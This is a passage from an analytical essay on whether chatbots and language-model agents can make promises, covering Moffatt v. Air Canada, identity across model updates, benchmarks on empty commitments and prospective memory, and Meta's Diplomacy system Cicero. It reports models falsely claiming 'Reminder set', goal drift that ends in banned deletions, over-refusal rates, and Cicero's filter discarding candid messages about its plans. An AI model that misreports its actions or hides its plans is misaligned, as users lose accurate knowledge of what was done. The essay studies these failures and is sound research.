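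The premise about causes is the easiest to challenge. Tiehen accepts that it is controversial. He also accepts that language models do fairly well on tests of theory of mind, but attributes this to a different mechanism from the human one. Developers also train agents by letting them act and rewarding what works, which is closer to testing causes by intervening than to reading records of what happened. Some evidence supports Tiehen. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) looked for a causal model of mental states and behaviour, which ordinary tests of social reasoning don't check for, and concluded that GPT-4o lacks core features of one. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and one model's failure can't establish a limit on all language models.

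Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue more broadly that a model's outputs have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that models can't plausibly have. On this view, "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot doesn't specify any act, so nothing could count as keeping the promise. Yet users understand such sentences easily and plan around them. Even if users supply the meaning themselves, a firm that deploys the chatbot can foresee how they will interpret the words.

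Chatbots also make promises when they apologise. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) reports an exchange from October 2024 in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its wrong answers had cost them $130, but didn't say what the question had been. Copilot apologised and offered to "make sure I provide the correct information this time." Magnus and colleagues draw on Nick Smith's account of apology, in which the weightiest apologies include a commitment not to do the same thing again.

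Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, like a bank's recorded apology for the wait. Chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint has no basis. Accepting an apology means treating the other party as accountable and able to make a credible commitment to do better. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots can't make such a commitment because they have no beliefs or intentions and can't plan. A better answer next time wouldn't show that the apology had expressed a decision to improve. Their argument counts against treating "I'll be more careful in future" as a promise by the chatbot, but a firm could still make that promise and then fix the chatbot.

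Magnus and colleagues are more willing to let users pretend that chatbots make assertions. They compare this to finding a patch of sky by pretending that some of the stars form a hunter called Orion. This kind of pretence is useful because it helps people learn facts about the world, whereas pretending that a chatbot is sorry teaches them nothing beyond the pretence. A pretend promise is more like the Orion case, because a user can plan her week around the reminders a system "promises" if they usually arrive. But she can rely on them only as she would on a good forecast, and she has no claim on anyone if a reminder doesn't come.

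All these arguments depend on facts about the speaker that the recipient of an email usually can't check. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, asks whether an emailed promise is still a promise when a language model may have written it. If only human authors can promise, people can no longer be confident that the promises in their inbox are real. Cousens suggests that, whatever the writer intended, we judge a message by what it adds to the "conversational score", a running record of what the parties have said and committed to. This would preserve promising by email, though like Atiyah's rule it could bind people who never meant to promise. It also leaves open who made the promise, and a commitment in the record has to belong to someone.

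### Who is bound

On the usual view, the system speaks as a proxy for a person or a company. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to Philip Nickel (2013), who compares the system to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The father is responsible for what she says. With a chatbot on a company's website, the company is the obvious candidate for the father's role.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page of the website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused the reduction. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil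 Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, a tort, which is a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract. It found that Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the misleading answer and lost money as a result. The tribunal didn't find that anyone had broken a promise or a contract. Contract terms came up only as a possible defence, which failed because Air Canada never produced them. In Owens's terms, the airline failed in the duties of someone who gives information, and the tribunal didn't have to decide whether it had promised anything.

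Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. The decision doesn't discuss the developer, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was.

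The Civil Resolution Tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misleading answer. It awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Honouring the chatbot's words would have cost the airline the same amount, but a claim for misrepresentation and a claim based on a promise don't always lead to the same result. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller who has already flown at full price that the airline will refund half the fare. He bought the ticket before getting that answer, so he may have lost nothing by relying on it. To get the refund, he would probably have to show that the airline had promised it, and Moffatt's case doesn't establish whether a chatbot can make such a promise on an airline's behalf.

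An agent can also speak for its user. If a woman's agent tells a plumber that she will be at home at ten, she has to be there. How far its words bind her depends on what she authorised. Green and Michel discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses what it writes. Similarly, a user who gives an agent her email account and tells it to manage her appointments endorses the appointments it makes, but not an offer to lend the plumber money. But the plumber can't see her instructions, so even when the agent's promise doesn't bind her, she may owe him something for a wasted trip.

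Williams and Bayne object to the proxy view that a general-purpose chatbot often has no clear principal, meaning a person or organisation it speaks for. Nobody at the developer wrote "I will remind you tomorrow" or knows that the chatbot did. They also adopt an objection from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads out a script only passes on the principal's words, and chatbots seem to do more than that. A proxy who chooses the words makes its own assertions about what the principal thinks, so it needs the mental capacities that the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary. This second objection is weaker for promises. A vending machine can sell a drink for its owner without believing anything about the owner, because the owner has decided that the machine's sales count as the owner's. A firm could likewise decide that its chatbot's promises count as the firm's.

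Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the proxy view leaves some promises with nobody to answer for them. He is responding partly to Nickel, who called it "absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise". Promises create obligations to particular people, so if you promise to mow a neighbour's lawn, the neighbour can complain in a way that strangers can't. Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant that keeps learning after it is sold. Its manual warns that it will take perhaps a year to learn what its owner wants. He agrees that if you order chocolate through it, Amazon owes you the chocolate. But suppose Alexa promises to buy you a new product when it becomes available, and then doesn't. Amazon can check that the program works properly, but it can't tell you why Alexa failed, and a device that is still learning isn't defective. Löhr concludes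 that you have a complaint but there is no person or company you can take it to.

Löhr thinks this leaves two options. People can broaden their notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, or they can decide that chatbots don't speak, which leaves them with no words for what chatbots do. He prefers the broader notion.

His example depends heavily on the warning in the manual. Without it, Amazon's position looks much like Air Canada's, which had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer even though no one explained why the chatbot gave it. Similarly, a shop that can't explain why an employee forgot an order still owes the customer the goods. With the warning, the owner has less reason to treat what Alexa says as a promise by anyone.

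Löhr's smaller examples are harder for the proxy view. When Alexa promises to find a better recipe and the next one is just as bad, few people would expect an apology from Amazon. But perhaps nobody owes the user a recipe, and the user can treat Alexa's sentence as a poor forecast. Holding Alexa itself responsible would achieve little unless it could explain itself, make amends or do better next time. Löhr needs to specify which of these a chatbot must be able to do under the broader notion.

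Anyone who still wants to hold the system to its word has to decide what "the system" is. The model, the trained network that produces the words, can serve huge numbers of conversations at once and usually doesn't change as a result of any of them. If the model were the promisor, it could promise one user to keep a price secret and another to reveal it, and would have to break one promise. The promisor could instead be the single conversation, which contains the words and the context needed to understand them, but a conversation that ends tonight can't keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow.

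Users can complain by name to the character that the model presents, such as Alexa, and it may outlast any conversation or model. Fintan Mallory (2023) thinks people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe with such a character. A promise inside the game wouldn't oblige anyone outside it. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory recognises no deep difference between chatbots and calculators, except that chatbots are better props for the game. Even if they are right, the character can't send a reminder unless someone runs a model under that name and gives it a record of the promise. If anything other than a person or a firm is the promisor, the best candidate is this arrangement of model, record and name, and its parts can change separately.

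### Whether the later system is the one that promised

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a promise that outlasts a change of character. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind and asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

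Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably believe that the middle-aged man can't release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man, who she thinks no longer exists. Parfit uses talk of successive selves to describe how much the links between earlier and later parts of a life, such as memories, intentions and character traits, have weakened. He isn't claiming that the husband has literally died. He thinks these links matter more than whether someone is strictly the same person.

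Parfit points out that a promise depends on the identity of both the promisee and the promisor, and either can change. Changes in the promisee are easy to allow for, since you can promise to help someone and all their later selves. It is harder to promise that you and all your later selves will help, because plausibly you can bind only your present self. If so, the obligation might be weaker for a later self with weaker links to the one who promised.

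The idea that weaker links to a past self reduce an obligation could become a convenient excuse. Parfit considers someone who says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, and replies that others could more plausibly say, "It was you." There is also reason to doubt that weaker links reduce the obligation at all. If a big enough change of heart cancelled a promise, Shiffrin's keen friend would lose the promise's protection just when she needed it most.

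Language-model agents can lose these links more abruptly than people usually do. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, distinguish continuity (remaining the same agent during one session) from persistence (remaining the same agent across sessions). They think language-model agents have trouble with both, because the models lack memory, their answers vary at random, and small changes of wording can alter them a great deal. Supplying the earlier conversation helps, but the agent's apparent persistence then depends on how someone selected or summarised the old text.

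For Perrier and Bennett, an agent persists if an observer could in principle recognise it from its behaviour across sessions. This test may show whether an assistant still behaves as it used to, but it is a poor guide to who owes what. A man who comes home from a war with a different temperament might fail it but still owe his debts, and a skilled impersonator might pass it without taking over anyone's debts. Perrier and Bennett mention another basis for identity for corporations, which have no body of their own and remain the same through stable institutions such as the law.

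Suppose an assistant promises on Monday to file a document on Thursday, and the firm that runs it replaces the model on Wednesday. The new model works under the same name and has the record of the promise from Monday's conversation, but its dispositions may differ, including the weight it gives to past promises. If the firm had kept the old model and the user had opened a new conversation on Thursday, the dispositions would be the same but the record could be missing. Memory and character are seldom this separate in people.

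An updated assistant that finds Monday's promise and gives it enough weight can keep it, as the woman who found her note about the ladder did. If it reads the promise but treats it as a stranger's, it is more like the middle-aged Russian. The old model can't try to keep the promise in a new conversation without the record, however well it would have behaved with the record.

If the firm is the promisor, replacing the model doesn't affect the obligation, just as a bank still owes its depositors their money after all its clerks have left. A firm can also promise that whatever assistant it runs on Thursday will file the document. This avoids Parfit's difficulty about binding later selves, because the firm is answering for its own future conduct. The same reasoning can settle who may release a promisor. Suppose a supplier promises a firm, through the firm's purchasing agent, to hold a price until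 Friday. The firm updates the agent, and the new version tells the supplier that it need not hold the price. If the new version has authority to speak for the firm, the supplier is released, even if the old version would not have agreed to it.

Copies that run at the same time raise a different problem. Parfit imagines surgeons putting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to think one of them is him rather than the other. But each has the links to him that would normally matter.

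Suppose an agent promises a customer one report, and a firm then copies the agent, together with its conversation so far, into five separate runs. The copies are better understood as sharing one obligation, which any of them can fulfil for all five, as either member of a couple can pay the rent they owe together. It would be odd to conclude that the customer can now demand five reports, or that the promise has lapsed because the original agent has no single successor.

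Suppose an agent promises a seller that it won't bid on a painting, and another run of the same model, working for a different client and unaware of the promise, bids. The second agent may have the same dispositions as the first, but it has no memory or record connecting it to the promise. Its bid isn't a breach unless the model itself was the promisor, just as one twin isn't bound by the other's promise. If both agents were working for the same client and the first had authority to make the promise, the client would have broken it, even though neither agent acted inconsistently with what it knew.

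## Checking what carries the promise to the time of action

An agent that says on Monday that it will file a document on Thursday needs something to link that statement to the filing. People mostly rely on memory, with diaries and other people's reminders as backup. A language-model agent relies on other mechanisms, most of which are part of the software around the model.

### What an agent retains

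The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same while people use the model, so it can read a calendar on Thursday as well as it could on Monday. If training has given it a tendency to do what it has said it will do, the weights carry that tendency too. But they contain no record of what it told a particular user on Monday.

Within a conversation, the text carries the promise. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how this text grows. The software gives the model the conversation so far (the context) and adds each newly drawn token, a word or piece of a word, until the reply is finished. Then the model stops running. When the user writes again, the software sends the model the earlier conversation along with the new message, so the model can read a promise from three messages ago. The promise is usually absent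 from the context of a new conversation.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it. Standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning between turns, as Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose an assistant reasons that it should check a file first and send it after the user's next message, but tells the user only "Leave it with me". When the next message arrives, the assistant can still see that reply, but it no longer has the plan to check the file and send it.

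Developers can give an agent notes, a searchable memory store, or a scheduler that starts it at a set time. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this surrounding software the harness. They warn that a conversation's text, a memory of past episodes, a record from which an agent can resume a task, and lasting authority to act are not interchangeable. Suppose an agent promises to pay a supplier's invoice on Thursday. It needs something to start it that day, a note about the invoice that it can find, and access to the bank account. If that access expires on Wednesday, the payment fails even if the agent starts on time and finds the note.

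Schedulers also differ in what they carry. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, gives the example of a user who mentions having an interview the next day. The assistant schedules a good-luck message for the morning. The user then says the interview is cancelled, but an ordinary timer sends the message anyway. In Yang's proposed design, the assistant reconsiders each planned message against the latest conversation before sending it. It can also schedule a time to decide, without preparing a message.

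This avoids the blunder, but it makes promises less secure. A timer that sends a fixed reminder will send it even if the model would no longer choose to. Yang's scheduler guarantees only that the assistant will decide again, so the assistant will send a promised reminder only if it still gives the promise enough weight.

### Whether there is an intention that nobody wrote down

A person who promises to file a document usually also intends to file it, whether or not she makes a note. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to argue that a chatbot need not have anything like this intention. A player asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the chatbot produces answers that fit its earlier ones, without choosing an object and sticking to it. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object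 that fits all its answers.

The player can check this by having the software generate the final reply again. Sometimes the chatbot names a different object that fits the answers equally well. The text before that reply is the same both times, so the same object should have come back if the text and the weights had already determined it. Shanahan and colleagues add that the problem is easy to fix by having the chatbot record an object in a hidden monologue.

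Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a measurement. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it to themselves. After an acknowledgement that the model had thought of one, they asked whether it was a particular number, and repeated this 200 times for each of the ten numbers. An honest player who has chosen a number would say yes to that number and no to the other nine. Averaged over many games, the chances of a yes must therefore add up to one, even if the player likes some numbers more than others:

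P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

The sum was zero for seven of the models, because they never answered yes to any number, and within 0.05 of zero for four more. When models did answer yes, they did so most often for the number seven, which is also a favourite with people.

The test can show that a player has no number, but it can't prove that a player has one, because the chances of ten separate guesses can happen to add up to about one. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, which looks like a pass, but the same version scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

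A longer game gave less clear results. The model had to pick an object and then answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the lack of a stable hidden choice. Yet when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 games. Most of the contradictions must therefore have had another cause, perhaps difficulty comparing objects reliably over a long conversation.

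Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof as well as an experiment. Suppose a chatbot is running a game of hangman, and the letters so far fit both "planet" and "magnet". The player guesses "p", which is in "planet" but not in "magnet". The transcript is the same whichever word the chatbot was supposed to have chosen, so its chances of saying yes are the same too. It therefore can't be guaranteed to answer correctly in both cases.

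The proof rules out only a free choice that leaves no mark on the transcript. A model that always chose "planet" when a game opened with the same words could work out the word again at every turn, without storing it, and never contradict itself.

To test whether chatbots kept to one secret word, Baldelli and colleagues copied each game at a chosen point. They asked for the word in one copy, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate. A consistent player would confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. Standard chat models of every size failed, as did memory systems built to search past conversations. Models did stay consistent when they had a private notepad, which they updated each turn and the software put back into their context. The researchers also ran a version in which the model plays a patient for a medical student to diagnose, because a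 patient whose illness keeps changing would teach the student the wrong lesson.

The evidence for planning within a single reply is better. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, they found activity representing words that could end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The chosen ending shaped the words that led up to it, much as Bratman's plan to fly home shapes what he does on Sunday afternoon, but it had to last for only one line.

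In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) test for intentions by observing a model's behaviour. A user tells a model that he is having a heart attack, and the model tells him to call an ambulance. If the model changes its advice, perhaps to taking aspirin, when the user adds that an ambulance is already coming, then it gave the first answer at least partly to get an ambulance called. On a multiple-choice version about helpful and harmless aims, GPT-4 and the largest models from several other families scored almost perfectly. The test identifies the aim of a reply, but a model could pass even if that aim lasted no longer than the reply.

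Unlike a hangman word, a promise is stated openly, and the transcript preserves it. Anything the promisor left unsaid, such as how it meant to do the job, is lost between turns. An unspoken intention to break the promise would also be lost, which will matter when deciding whether a breach was planned. A record found in time can be enough for the promisor to keep the promise, as it was for the woman with the ladder.

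### Promises that nothing could carry out

Often there is no note, or nobody will read it. Tang and colleagues call a promise to do something after the current turn an empty commitment if nothing in the system's tools or running arrangements could carry it out. A turn includes everything the system does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user.

They distinguish three kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the system has no tool for the job, as when an assistant without email says "I'll email you the summary". In a temporal failure, the system won't be running at the right moment and can't arrange to be. In an agentive failure, the system promises that someone else will act, for example that a colleague will call back, but it can't pass work to anyone. One promise can fail in several of these ways.

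If a suitable tool exists, the promise isn't empty, but the model still has to use the tool. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored if the model calls an enabling tool in the same turn, for instance by creating the reminder it has just promised, and unanchored if it doesn't. Their test checks only for the right type of call, so an assistant that promises a reminder for 9 a.m. and sets it for 9 p.m. would pass. They also count false action claims, such as "Reminder set" when no tool has set one.

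In their experiment, they gave models 293 requests for things like reminders, callbacks and notifications that a job had finished. They tested the models in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to hand work to human staff.

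Four small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. Empty commitments accounted for 37.2 percentage points of this and false action claims for 8.7. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for the best model to 59.7% for the worst. The overall rate fell to 14.8% with a scheduler, 28.8% with lasting memory, and 23.7% with access to staff.

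How often this would happen in ordinary use depends on what people ask for. In the setup without tools, across a general assistant and a customer-support assistant, the failure rate was 26.2% for requests taken from voice-assistant commands, 12.0% for genuine customer-support requests, and 51.7% for requests that Tang and colleagues wrote from templates. The templated requests made up just over half the set because the chat logs contained almost no requests for later action. Requests to remember something for next time, most of which came from templates, led to failures in 82.0% of responses.

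A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of responses in the setup without tools. It mostly told the user that it couldn't do what they wanted, or explained how they could arrange it. With a scheduler available, it left 1.2% of its commitments unanchored. But GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled every response, including its own, and it ran under different settings from the smaller models. The human annotators checked only the labels on the smaller models' responses. The difference of more than 40 points from the smaller models is probably too large for lenient labelling to explain, but the exact figure of 4.4% deserves less confidence than the others.

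The annotators' 400 labels also show how reliable the automatic checker is on the small models. It flagged 92% of the responses that the annotators considered failures, and the annotators agreed with about 69% of its flags. It usually erred by mistaking an honest refusal or a clarifying question for an empty promise. Tang and colleagues counted all such disagreements in the models' favour and put the failure rate without tools at 31.5% or more.

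They then tried three fixes, described here from least to most computation. The first adds a short paragraph of facts to the model's instructions, such as that it runs only when the user writes. The second, a "capability card", tells the model to call the scheduler now or not promise anything for later. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Over-refusal means declining a request that the system could have met.

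| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Facts alone help when a model can't do what the user asks and should say so. They don't help a model that has a scheduler but doesn't use it, since knowing that it won't run tomorrow doesn't lead it to call the scheduler today. Rewriting the reply doesn't set the reminder either. It changes "I'll remind you at nine" into an admission that the model has arranged no reminder, so the user is better informed but still won't be reminded.

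### Whether agents that do run again remember to act

An agent may run again at the right time, with the promise in front of it, and still do nothing. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right time prospective memory, and they distinguish it from recalling the task when asked. For example, someone who would say, if asked, that she promised to post a letter may still walk past the postbox without posting it.

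*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a psychological test that resembles a board game. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, chooses what to do next in the scene, and decides whether any of its pending tasks is due. Some tasks depend on the time and others on an event, and the agent discovers some of the events only by checking a clock, an inbox or another source. Some tasks are cancelled or changed during the week, and the menu of actions includes decoys.

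Liu and Gabriel score agents with a measure called F1, which falls when an agent misses tasks or takes unnecessary actions. F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of due tasks the agent did on time, FP is the number of actions it took that weren't due, and FN is the number of due tasks it missed. If ten tasks are due and an agent does six of them on time but also takes four actions that weren't due, it would score 60%.

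Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and several much smaller ones, averaged 60.0% without any help. Keeping a running list of pending tasks raised the average to 62.8%. The best arrangement, at 65.1%, let the agent choose whether to receive regular prompts to check its sources. Liu and Gabriel attribute that figure to GPT-5.4 in their abstract, but their tables show it is the average of all eight models and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%. They ran each combination of model and arrangement once, on the same simulated week, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

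The list's modest effect suggests that agents did not fail mainly because they lost track of what they had to do. The list cut unnecessary actions by about a third but did little for tasks that the agent learned about on one day and had to do on another. Agents completed 44.6% of those tasks without the list and 37.5% with it, though there were only seven such tasks in the week. With compulsory prompts every half hour, agents across the eight models took 489 actions that weren't due, compared with 199 without help. A user may not mind getting a second reminder, but an agent that pays an invoice every time it is prompted could do serious harm.

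*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) separates remembering from acting more directly. In one scenario, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says he has arrived. A helpful assistant reminds him about the cello without being asked. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues took the same conversations and asked the assistant where the cello was.

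GPT-4o answered the direct question correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. It gave the reminder without being asked over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations, but under 40% of the time in the longest. The information was available to the model throughout, but in the longest conversations "I've arrived" usually didn't trigger the reminder.

An assistant that has promised a reminder is in a better position than this, because the conversation contains an explicit undertaking. When Zhang and colleagues changed the user's opening remark to ask for a reminder, GPT-4.1's success rate in scenarios like the cello one rose from 57.4% to 100%. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, it was 80.6%. When the user's last message also contained an unrelated request, the rate was 60.2% in the ordinary conversations and 40.7% in the long ones. So an explicit commitment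 seems to make later action much more likely, but a distraction in the last message can undo much of the gain. The experiment changed what the user asked for, so it didn't test whether the assistant's own "I will" would have the same effect.

Stored notes can also fail to come up when they are needed. Memory systems that search for entries resembling the latest message often missed the entry about the cello, because "I've arrived" and "the cello is in the boot" share almost no words. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, such a search lowered the overall score from 60.0% to 51.6%, while a system that kept key facts permanently in the model's context reached 62.3%. A promise in a memory store needs a cue that will retrieve it when it is time to act. If the promise has a date, the date could be that cue.

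Stronger reasoning improved these results but led to more unneeded reminders. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting gave the needed reminder in 98.2% of the standard cases, but when the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly kept quiet only 43.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such models adopt a habit of always reminding. An agent with that habit would keep most promises to remind, but it would also go on reminding after the promisee had said not to bother. Neither benchmark tested GPT-6.1 Sol, so the newest models may be better at both giving needed reminders and withholding unneeded ones.

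### Long tasks between the promise and the act

Zhang and colleagues also measured how demanding work affects a pending task. They gave a Qwen3 model a fact to act on later, then had it work on difficult mathematics problems before the time came to act. The model acted on the fact about 76% of the time after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% of the time after those that took about 50,000. Length was only part of the explanation. When the reasoning ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, the model acted in 47.1% of the cases where it had solved the problem and 37.8% of those where it had got it wrong.

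Long tasks can also change what an agent is trying to do. Researchers call this goal drift, and it differs from forgetting because the agent may still be able to recite its original instructions. An assistant asked to tidy an archive without deleting anything might begin by moving files, then merge some duplicates, and end up deleting whatever looks redundant, even though it could quote the ban on deletion at any point.

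Ward and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. They call a trait stationary if it stays the same during an interaction, and reflective if it mirrors how the model has already behaved in that interaction. In their experiments, truthfulness and harmfulness were stationary in some contexts and reflective in others. If an agent's reliability is reflective, one lapse makes the next more likely. When an assistant has put off a promised check twice, the transcript it relies on to keep the promise also contains two examples of putting it off. But Ward and colleagues worked with language models from 2024 and earlier, and they didn't follow agents through tasks lasting hours or days, so their results don't show how much drift this produces in practice.

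### Breach, careless promise or forgetting

Suppose several assistants each tell a user "I'll remind you at nine tomorrow", and none of the reminders arrives. Assume the words bind someone, most plausibly the firm that runs the assistant. A person who knew only that no reminder came would treat the cases alike, even though the reminders failed for different reasons.

An assistant with no scheduler should not have promised to send a reminder at nine o'clock. Tang and colleagues distinguish such an empty commitment from a broken promise, because anyone who knows the setup can detect the fault before nine. But an empty commitment can also become a broken promise. The firm could still send the reminder some other way, and if it doesn't, its own choice of software is hardly an excuse. Similarly, a coach company that sells seats on a coach it doesn't own makes a bad promise on the day of the sale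 and breaks it on the day of the trip.

With a scheduler in place, the assistant did nothing wrong by promising the reminder. If it never called the scheduler, it broke the promise through ordinary neglect, and the neglect happened straight away, while the user was still there to be told. An assistant that said "Reminder set" when it had set nothing instead gave false information about the present, and the user's complaint resembles Moffatt's against Air Canada.

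An assistant can forget a promise only if the scheduler and the software that retrieves its notes both worked. Suppose the scheduler started the assistant at nine with the promise in its context, and the assistant answered an overnight email instead. This lapse of prospective memory explains the breach but does not excuse it. If the software failed to retrieve the note containing the promise, the assistant was never in a position to remember, and whoever designed the retrieval is at fault.

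A judge can usually tell which of these cases occurred by checking the system's records, but not from the missing reminder alone. The configuration shows whether any tool could have sent the reminder, the log of tool calls shows whether the assistant used it, and the context at nine o'clock shows whether the assistant could still read the promise. The records may instead show that the assistant read the promise, weighed it against something else and chose the other option. In that case the assistant didn't forget, and the judge has to ask about the change of plan itself.

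## Judging a system that changed its plans after speaking: Cicero

Even when records show that a system changed its plan, people can still disagree about whether it lied. This happened with Cicero, an AI system that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Players usually need help from one another's armies and fleets, but nothing forces them to give the help they agreed to. As Meta AI explains in its introduction to the game, players "can misrepresent their plans and double-deal."

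Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league without telling its 82 opponents that one player was an AI (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, 2022). Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%.

Cicero is an old system, and its language model had only 2.7 billion parameters. It is still a good test case because one component made its plans and another wrote its messages, and its developers described in detail how the two were connected.

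### From plan to message and back to planning

Cicero first predicted what every player would do, based on the board and the conversations so far. It then chose the orders that would serve it best if those predictions were right. Before writing to another player, it also chose which of that player's plausible orders would help Cicero most. Bakhtin and colleagues call these two sets of orders together an intent. The language model wrote messages to fit the intent, filters rejected some of them, and Cicero sent one that passed.

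Cicero recomputed its intent every time it sent or received a message, and acted on the latest one at the end of the turn. Bakhtin and colleagues show how a single reply could change its plan. In their example, Cicero, playing France, has just suggested to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and sends the fleet against Edinburgh. If England agrees but asks France to move two armies away from the coast, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are.

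So Cicero's plans did respond to what people said to it. But an intent in this technical sense is only the set of orders the planner currently prefers. Bratman's plan to fly home on Sunday resists reconsideration, while Cicero reconsidered its orders after every message it sent or received.

### What made the messages match the plan

Cicero's language model learned to negotiate from 12.9 million messages written by people playing Diplomacy, some of whom were lying. Suppose a player promised to stay out of Belgium and then attacked it. If the training data had paired that promise with the attack, the model would have learned to promise to stay out of Belgium when the plan was to attack it.

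To avoid this, the developers paired each message with the orders it seemed to announce. A second model, trained on turns in which the players appeared to have told the truth, inferred these orders. To select those turns, the developers estimated how likely it was that someone would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

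During play, the language model received the orders that Cicero intended to give that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". The planner also chose a single set of orders for Cicero each time, so that its messages wouldn't describe one plan while it favored another. Expert players on the team checked unfiltered messages in 126 game situations and found that 93% were consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version of the model that saw the board but not the plan.

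A filter then checked for messages that contradicted the plan. It used a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation, and rejected a message if sending it would make Cicero's planned orders look clearly less likely. The team tested the filter on 1,013 messages, 20 of which experts had marked as contradicting the plan. It caught 65% of those 20.

Another filter discouraged frankness. When the choice of message seemed to matter most, Cicero drafted eight messages, estimated how each would affect the recipient's play, and dropped the three that were worst for its own plan. An honest description of a planned attack helps the victim defend against it, so a candid message was more likely to be dropped than a friendly remark that left the victim undefended. Cicero could still avoid saying anything false by talking about something else.

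Cicero's messages were also tied to its plans only for the current turn. To save time, Cicero didn't plan its orders for later turns and instead used a model that imitated what people tend to propose. If it promised help for the following year, the promise reflected a guess about what a human player might plan rather than a decision Cicero had made.

### Why an earlier message did not bind a later plan

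None of these measures required Cicero's next plan to respect a message it had already sent. Earlier messages stayed in the record that the planner used, but they had little weight there. When Cicero chose its own orders, it gave each possible set a value:

value = expected score + 0.003 × ln(probability that a person would give these orders)

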